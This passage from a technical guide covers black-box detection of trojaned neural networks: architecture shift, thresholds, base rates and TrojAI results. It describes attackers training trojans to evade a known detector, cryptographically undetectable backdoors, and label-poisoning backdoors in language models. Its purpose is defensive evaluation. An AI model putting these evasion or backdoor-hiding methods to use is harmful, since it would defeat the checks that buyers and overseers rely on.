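ArcGen works on the output lists themselves. Two extra layers, called alignment layers, transform each list before the meta-classifier reads it. A separate small network, the discriminator, tries to guess the architecture from the transformed list. The queries and alignment layers train against it, so they learn to minimise

*L*(trojan verdict) − λ·*L*(architecture guess)

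where both losses are cross-entropies. A better guess by the discriminator raises the total, which pushes the queries and layers towards lists that look alike in every architecture. A further loss uses groups of reference models that have the same trigger and target class but different architectures. It penalises the angle between their transformed lists.

The two losses account for most of the improvement. Removing them while keeping the extra layers lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.59 on MobileNetV2 and from 0.84 to 0.51 on ShuffleNetV2. These scores are about the same as MNTD's, so a larger meta-classifier alone does not solve the problem.

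When Yang and colleagues instead applied the losses to the raw outputs, training did not converge, and the AUC was 0.51 even on the simple network, one of the references. Tuning the queries alone apparently could not produce outputs that revealed the trojan but not the architecture. This may be a failure of the optimisation, but it suggests that better queries would not be enough without some processing of the outputs.

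ArcGen also reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.88 on three vision transformers with patch triggers, even though its references were all convolutional networks. It did poorly on EfficientNetB0, with an AUC of 0.62, which a different choice of references raised to 0.90. But a tester who doesn't know the target's architecture can't reliably choose the right references.

### Normalised outputs, sorted outputs and structured queries

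These remedies are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

To normalise the outputs for one query, the tester subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The logits 4, 1 and −1 become 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, and so do 8, 2 and −2. This removes a difference in scale, but it also removes the model's confidence, so a detector that relies on confidence would lose some of its signal.

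Sorting the outputs from highest to lowest makes their original order irrelevant, and keeping only the top five would also allow for models with different numbers of classes. But sorting each query's outputs separately hides whether several queries push a model towards the same class, which is a useful clue. It would be better to rank the classes once, by their average output over all queries, and use that order for every query.

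Huster and Ekwedike tested a measure of this kind on trojaned models. They compute the share of image pairs in which a perturbation made for one image changes the other's label, counting only changes into the most common new class. This gives a single value regardless of how many classes there are or how they are ordered. A detector trained on TrojAI's round 1, with three architectures and five classes, had an AUC of 0.77 on round 2, with 22 architectures and up to 25 classes. Training on round 2 itself gave 0.78. A detector trained on round 3 did less well on round 1, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.87 for one trained on round 1. The method is not a black-box test, because it needs each target model's gradients to compute new perturbations.

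In experiments by Kahana and colleagues, structured queries from a shared generator overfit less than directly tuned queries. They might also depend less on the quirks of one architecture, but the experiments did not test this, since they included neither trojans nor held-out architectures.

### Retraining only the meta-classifier

Retraining the meta-classifier on models of the new architecture, while keeping the queries fixed, can correct a reversed or distorted reading. This needs only the models' outputs, so the tester can use labelled models that are accessible through an interface but have secret weights. It saves little computing time, since most of that time goes to training the reference models. The main advantage is that it fits fewer parameters than relearning the queries as well, so it should need fewer models.

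García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar (2022) ran the closest test on trojans in *PerD*, using text models from TrojAI. They insert an extra token into clean texts and record how much it lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, takes a histogram of these drops as input. In one version the token is random noise, so only the classifier is trained, not the queries. They trained both a separate classifier for each of three architectures (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA) and a shared one for all three. The table gives the AUC in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some of the training models.

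| Task | Models | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Named entities | 42 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Question answering | 84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

García Soto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the histograms. In question answering, the histograms looked alike across architectures, so a shared classifier benefited from three times as many examples. In sentiment analysis, the histograms differed, and the researchers conclude that separate classifiers work better there. That conclusion rests on 12 validation models, and cross-validation shows no difference. With so few models, the results support only a loose rule that architectures should be pooled if their clean models give similar outputs and otherwise trained on separately. The results do not show that queries tuned on one architecture remain useful on another after the classifier is retrained.

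### An order for the diagnosis

The checks that take the least work should come first, because each can make the next unnecessary. All of them require some models with the target's architecture. If the tester doesn't know the architecture, Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from the target's answers with methods like those of Oh and colleagues, but did not test this with MNTD.

1. Compare the scores of clean models. Check the order of the classes and the preprocessing with labelled images, then train about 30 clean models of the new architecture and score them. If their scores match those of familiar clean models, there is no shift, but the detector may still miss trojans.
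2. Recalibrate. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 30 clean scores gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1 in 31, or about 3%, if the target's clean counterparts resemble these models. Then train about 30 trojaned models and compute the AUC within the new architecture. An AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.05. If it is close to the familiar value, nothing more is needed. Recalibration cannot improve the ranking itself: when Huster and Ekwedike calibrated their detector on sets of size 1 to 10, the AUC stayed at 0.962, while the cross-entropy of its probabilities fell from 0.38 to 0.28.
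3. Retrain the meta-classifier with the old queries. This is most promising if the AUC is well below 0.5, since the queries then still separate the models. Sixty models are few for a list of 430 numbers, so a simple classifier with a strong penalty on large weights is safer than a two-layer network. The tester needs to hold back some models for the test.
4. Retune the queries, together with the meta-classifier, on many models of the new architecture and of others that resemble it. For ArcGen's three reference architectures, Yang and colleagues trained 1,536 models, which took 48 hours on eight graphics cards. Training MNTD on them afterwards took about half an hour, and training ULP just under six hours.

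## Acting on a verdict

The decision threshold should come from the scores of clean models that were not used to train the queries or the meta-classifier. These models should have the same architecture as the target, since typical scores can differ between architectures.

Suppose the tester has 99 such models and flags any target that scores above the fifth highest of them. A clean target trained in a similar way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm. That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 models the tester might have trained. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 1.7% and 10%. With 999 clean models and the threshold at the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%.

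The detection rate is the share of held-out trojaned models that the detector flags at the same threshold. Detectors with the same AUC can have different detection rates, even at the same false-alarm rate. If 80% of trojaned models outscore every clean model and the other 20% are indistinguishable from clean ones, the AUC is 0.90 and the detector catches 81% of trojaned models at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and trojaned models instead follow normal distributions with equal variance, the same AUC and false-alarm rate give a detection rate of only 57%.

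Scores that look like probabilities also need checking. In round 16 of the TrojAI contests, the weight classifier of Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.89, but the cross-entropy of its probabilities was 0.69, no better than assigning every model a 50% probability of having a trojan. The classifier ranked the models well, so a tester could still have set a useful threshold on its scores.

### How common trojans are

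The meaning of a flag also depends on how many of the models under test are trojaned in the first place. If that share is π, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *a*, then

P(trojaned, given a flag) = *d*·π / (*d*·π + *a*·(1 − π))

For a detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, this gives:

| Share of all models that are trojaned | Share of flagged models that are trojaned | Share of passed models that are trojaned |
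|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

In the last row, 100 of every 10,000 models are trojaned, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean models, which is 495, so only 90 of the 585 flagged models are trojaned.

Most published tests use equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, as in the first row. A marketplace is probably closer to the last row, and Xu and colleagues say that most models on offer are benign. The tester rarely knows π, so it is best to calculate the result for several plausible values.

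If one model in a hundred is trojaned and nine in ten flags should be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the tester would need about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. That takes ten hours for small digit classifiers at 12 seconds each, but 125 days for networks that take an hour each.

Running a second test on the flagged models usually takes fewer resources. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, it flags 81 of the 90 trojaned models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones. A model flagged by both tests then has a 77% probability of being trojaned, but the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. The errors are more likely to be independent if the second test works differently, for example by reconstructing a trigger, than if it uses another set of learned queries trained on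 the same reference models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, also suggests pairing less accurate defences that need few resources with accurate ones that need more.

The tester can reject a flagged model or try to repair it. Testing first is better than repairing every model, because repair takes a lot of computation and can make clean models less accurate, as Xu and colleagues note. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. They score a repair by multiplying the relative drop in the trigger's success rate by the share of clean accuracy that survives. If the success rate falls from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 87%, the score is 0.90 × 0.97, or 0.87. A tester who has only a flag from a query-based detector can't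 calculate this score, because it requires the trigger.

### What the interface returns

MNTD and ULP both read the scores of all classes, so a service that rounds the scores removes some of the information. With two decimals, the probabilities 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The logits of the last two classes differ by 2, but the difference computed from the rounded probabilities is 1.6. Rounding loses more information when the model is confident. Logits of 12, 2 and 0 give rounded probabilities of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00, so the two losing classes can no longer be compared.

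Labels alone contain even less information, as Oh and colleagues found when identifying model attributes from ordinary images. The amount lost may differ for trojans and tuned queries.

A tester can measure how much detection performance is lost before using such a service. The reference models return full scores, so the tester can round them as the service does, or reduce them to labels, then retrain the meta-classifier and compute the AUC on held-out models. The queries should keep the values learned with full scores. Tuning them on rounded outputs would fail because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves a rounded score unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

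### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can calculate the score a model will receive, and can train a trojaned model to get a low score while still performing its task. Xu and colleagues found that such models always evaded ordinary MNTD, with negligible loss of accuracy and trigger success. The tester should therefore keep the queries and the meta-classifier secret. This is difficult if the seller hosts the model, because every test sends the queries to the seller.

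Xu and colleagues designed a variant to counter attackers who know everything about the method except some random numbers. The tester draws the meta-classifier's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries on the existing reference models. The attacker has to guess the weights, so in the experiment the attacker draws another random meta-classifier, tunes queries for it, and trains trojaned models that pass it. The table shows how well the tester's meta-classifier detects these models.

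| Task | Trigger | AUC, ordinary trojans | AUC, trojans trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | patch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MNIST digits | blended | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | patch | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | blended | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Speech commands | short segment | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Speech commands | blended | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity records | a few hours | 1.00 | 0.97 |
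| Electricity records | blended | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | one or two words | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With random weights, the meta-classifier has a mean AUC of 0.96 on ordinary trojans, close to the 0.97 of the trained version, and 0.89 on trojans trained to evade detection. Random weights therefore reduce performance on ordinary trojans only slightly, at least on familiar architectures. They did better than trained weights on CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, perhaps because a meta-classifier with fixed weights cannot overfit.

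Evasion lowered the AUC of the randomised detector on all nine tasks, so the figures do not support the claims by Xu and colleagues that detection improves in some cases and that evasion can make a trojan easier to find. The two apparent improvements, on CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, come from comparing the randomised detector under attack with the ordinary detector without an attack.

The test also covers only one strategy, in which the attacker trains against a single guess at the meta-classifier. A model that passes many random meta-classifiers might be harder to detect, so 0.89 should not count as a guarantee. Another reason for caution is that MNTD did no better than chance on the evasive trojans in the final round of the 2022 competition.

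Each new draw of random weights for the meta-classifier requires new queries, which took about two minutes to train for MNIST, and a new threshold, because scores from two random meta-classifiers may be on different scales. The tester can use the same weights for a whole batch of models as long as the weights stay secret.

### Trojans that no efficient querying can find

Some trojans cannot be detected by any black-box test, however well the tester chooses the queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this using digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

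In a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the model runs a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier. The check changes the output only when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. They give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest service. Someone with the secret key could change a few low-order digits in an application and get the loan approved. The bank could test the classifier for years without finding such an application.

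The theorem applies to every training procedure and rests on these assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The tester's computation is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- The tester sees only the model's outputs and does not have the secret key.

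Under these conditions, the tester has only a negligible chance of finding any input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. The trojaned model therefore answers every MNTD or ULP query as the clean original would and gets the same score. At any threshold, the detection rate *d* equals the false-alarm rate *a*, so the formula for a flagged model reduces to π, the share of trojaned models before the test. More queries, interactive queries or more reference models would not change this.

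The theorem does not show that such trojans are common, and it does not cover a tester who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from such a tester. They have a separate result for trojans that stay hidden even when the tester can read the weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output layer. That result also needs stronger assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems.

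How the attacker reaches the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. If a training procedure can learn the rule from the poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

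Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger rule applied to lists of 16 numbers and depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the list, the trojaned models followed the rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models learned to recognise triggers with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. When the secret involved all 16 positions, both accuracies stayed at about 0.5, which is chance.

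This is of limited use to a black-box tester, because the defender in Kaneko's theorem can read the weights and has a supply of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model contains a trojan. It does show that cryptographic hiding is available to a seller who provides the finished model but not to someone who can only mislabel training data.

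A buyer can also try to disable a trojan without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the classifier's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. It needs only black-box access, and it works if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. However, larger noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

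### Lessons from the TrojAI contests

The TrojAI programme collected trojan detectors from many teams over several years. Detectors that did well in one round of the contest did not always do well in others. Reese and colleagues tested the detectors submitted for image-classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors did well on their own round each time, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3.

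The report also compares results on each round's training models with results on models the teams had not seen. Three early round 4 submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the unseen ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but improved enough on the unseen ones to meet the round's target. This is another reason to save one set of models for the final test and to take the published error rates from that set.

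The programme's two main approaches to detection were weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available, but it performed much worse on large, complex architectures. Trigger reconstruction was slower but arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew. Methods for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text, and needed substantial changes. These comparisons do not measure how MNTD or ULP would perform, because learned queries were not one of the two main approaches. However, MNTD and ULP also depend on reference models, as weight analysis does, and any trained detector can overfit.

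Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Learned queries might also detect such weaknesses if the weaknesses affect the model's outputs in the same way as planted trojans.

A flag caused by a natural trojan is a false alarm if the buyer wants to know whether the seller tampered with the model, but it may be a correct warning if the buyer wants to know whether anyone could exploit it. Natural trojans can also distort the threshold. If the seller's data contains a shortcut that the tester's data does not, the tester cannot tell from its own clean models how high an honest model from that seller might score.

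### When the weights are available

A tester who has the weights and enough labelled models can use the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues, which treats each weight as a separate measurement. The method first selects up to 25 layers whose weights best separate clean from trojaned models, and divides each layer's weights by their standard deviation. It then picks the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the models and trains a logistic regression on them. If all the models started from one pretrained network, subtracting that network's weights first makes the changes easier to compare.

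When models are trained from random starting weights, the same feature may end up in the tenth neuron of one network and the fiftieth of another, so comparing their weights position by position is mostly meaningless. Sorting the weights in each group by size removes the dependence on position. On networks from the 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets fine-tuned from a pretrained network in TrojAI's round 11, because the positions in those networks carried useful information.

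A shortage of reference models makes the classifier less reliable. Round 9 had nine combinations of text task and architecture, with only about 23 training models for each instead of the roughly 50 the classifier usually needs, and many of the classifiers did poorly. With more training models, the average AUC was 0.77. In question answering, the round's hardest task, detection worked better on the smaller architectures. Huster and colleagues suggest that a trojan leaves fewer traces in a large network because the network has spare capacity.

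Weight classification has clear advantages over learned queries when these conditions hold. It does not depend on what an interface returns, and it can leave out the final layer when models have different numbers of classes. On the 2022 competition's networks, it worked far better than MNTD. But a weight classifier for one architecture cannot score another, while learned queries still return a score, though it may be meaningless. Both methods can fail when the trojans change, as the weight classifier did in round 13. The only method with an AUC above 0.8 in that round reached 0.93 using a form of trigger reconstruction.

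### Choosing a method and reporting the result

Learned queries suit a tester who must check many models for the same task, sees full output scores but no weights, and can train reference models that resemble the targets. They work best as a first screen, followed by a different kind of test on the models they flag.

A weight classifier is the better first choice when the weights and about 50 labelled models per architecture are available, at least for small and medium-sized networks. Trigger reconstruction is more suitable when the weights are available but there are few or no reference models, or when a buyer has only one model to check. Neither learned queries nor these alternatives are enough for a large language model. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or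 the context of a conversation.

Whichever method the tester uses, a report of the verdict should state:

- the model's score, the threshold, and the number and architecture of the clean models that set the threshold;
- the false-alarm and detection rates at that threshold, with their uncertainty, as well as the AUC;
- the probability that the model is trojaned, for several assumed shares of trojaned models;
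- the kinds of trojans and training settings in the test models;
- whether the interface returned full scores, rounded scores or labels;
- who has had access to the queries and the meta-classifier.

For an invented traffic-sign model, the main finding might read: "The model scored 3.1, above the threshold of 2.4, which is the fifth-highest score among 99 clean ResNet18 models. At this threshold, the expected false-alarm rate is 5%, and the detector caught 90 of 100 held-out models with patch trojans. If 1% of models like this one are trojaned, the probability that this one is trojaned is about 15%; if 10% are, it is about 67%. We recommend trigger reconstruction before rejecting the model." For a model below the threshold, the report should state that the test found no sign of the kinds of trojan it covered, and should not call the model clean.
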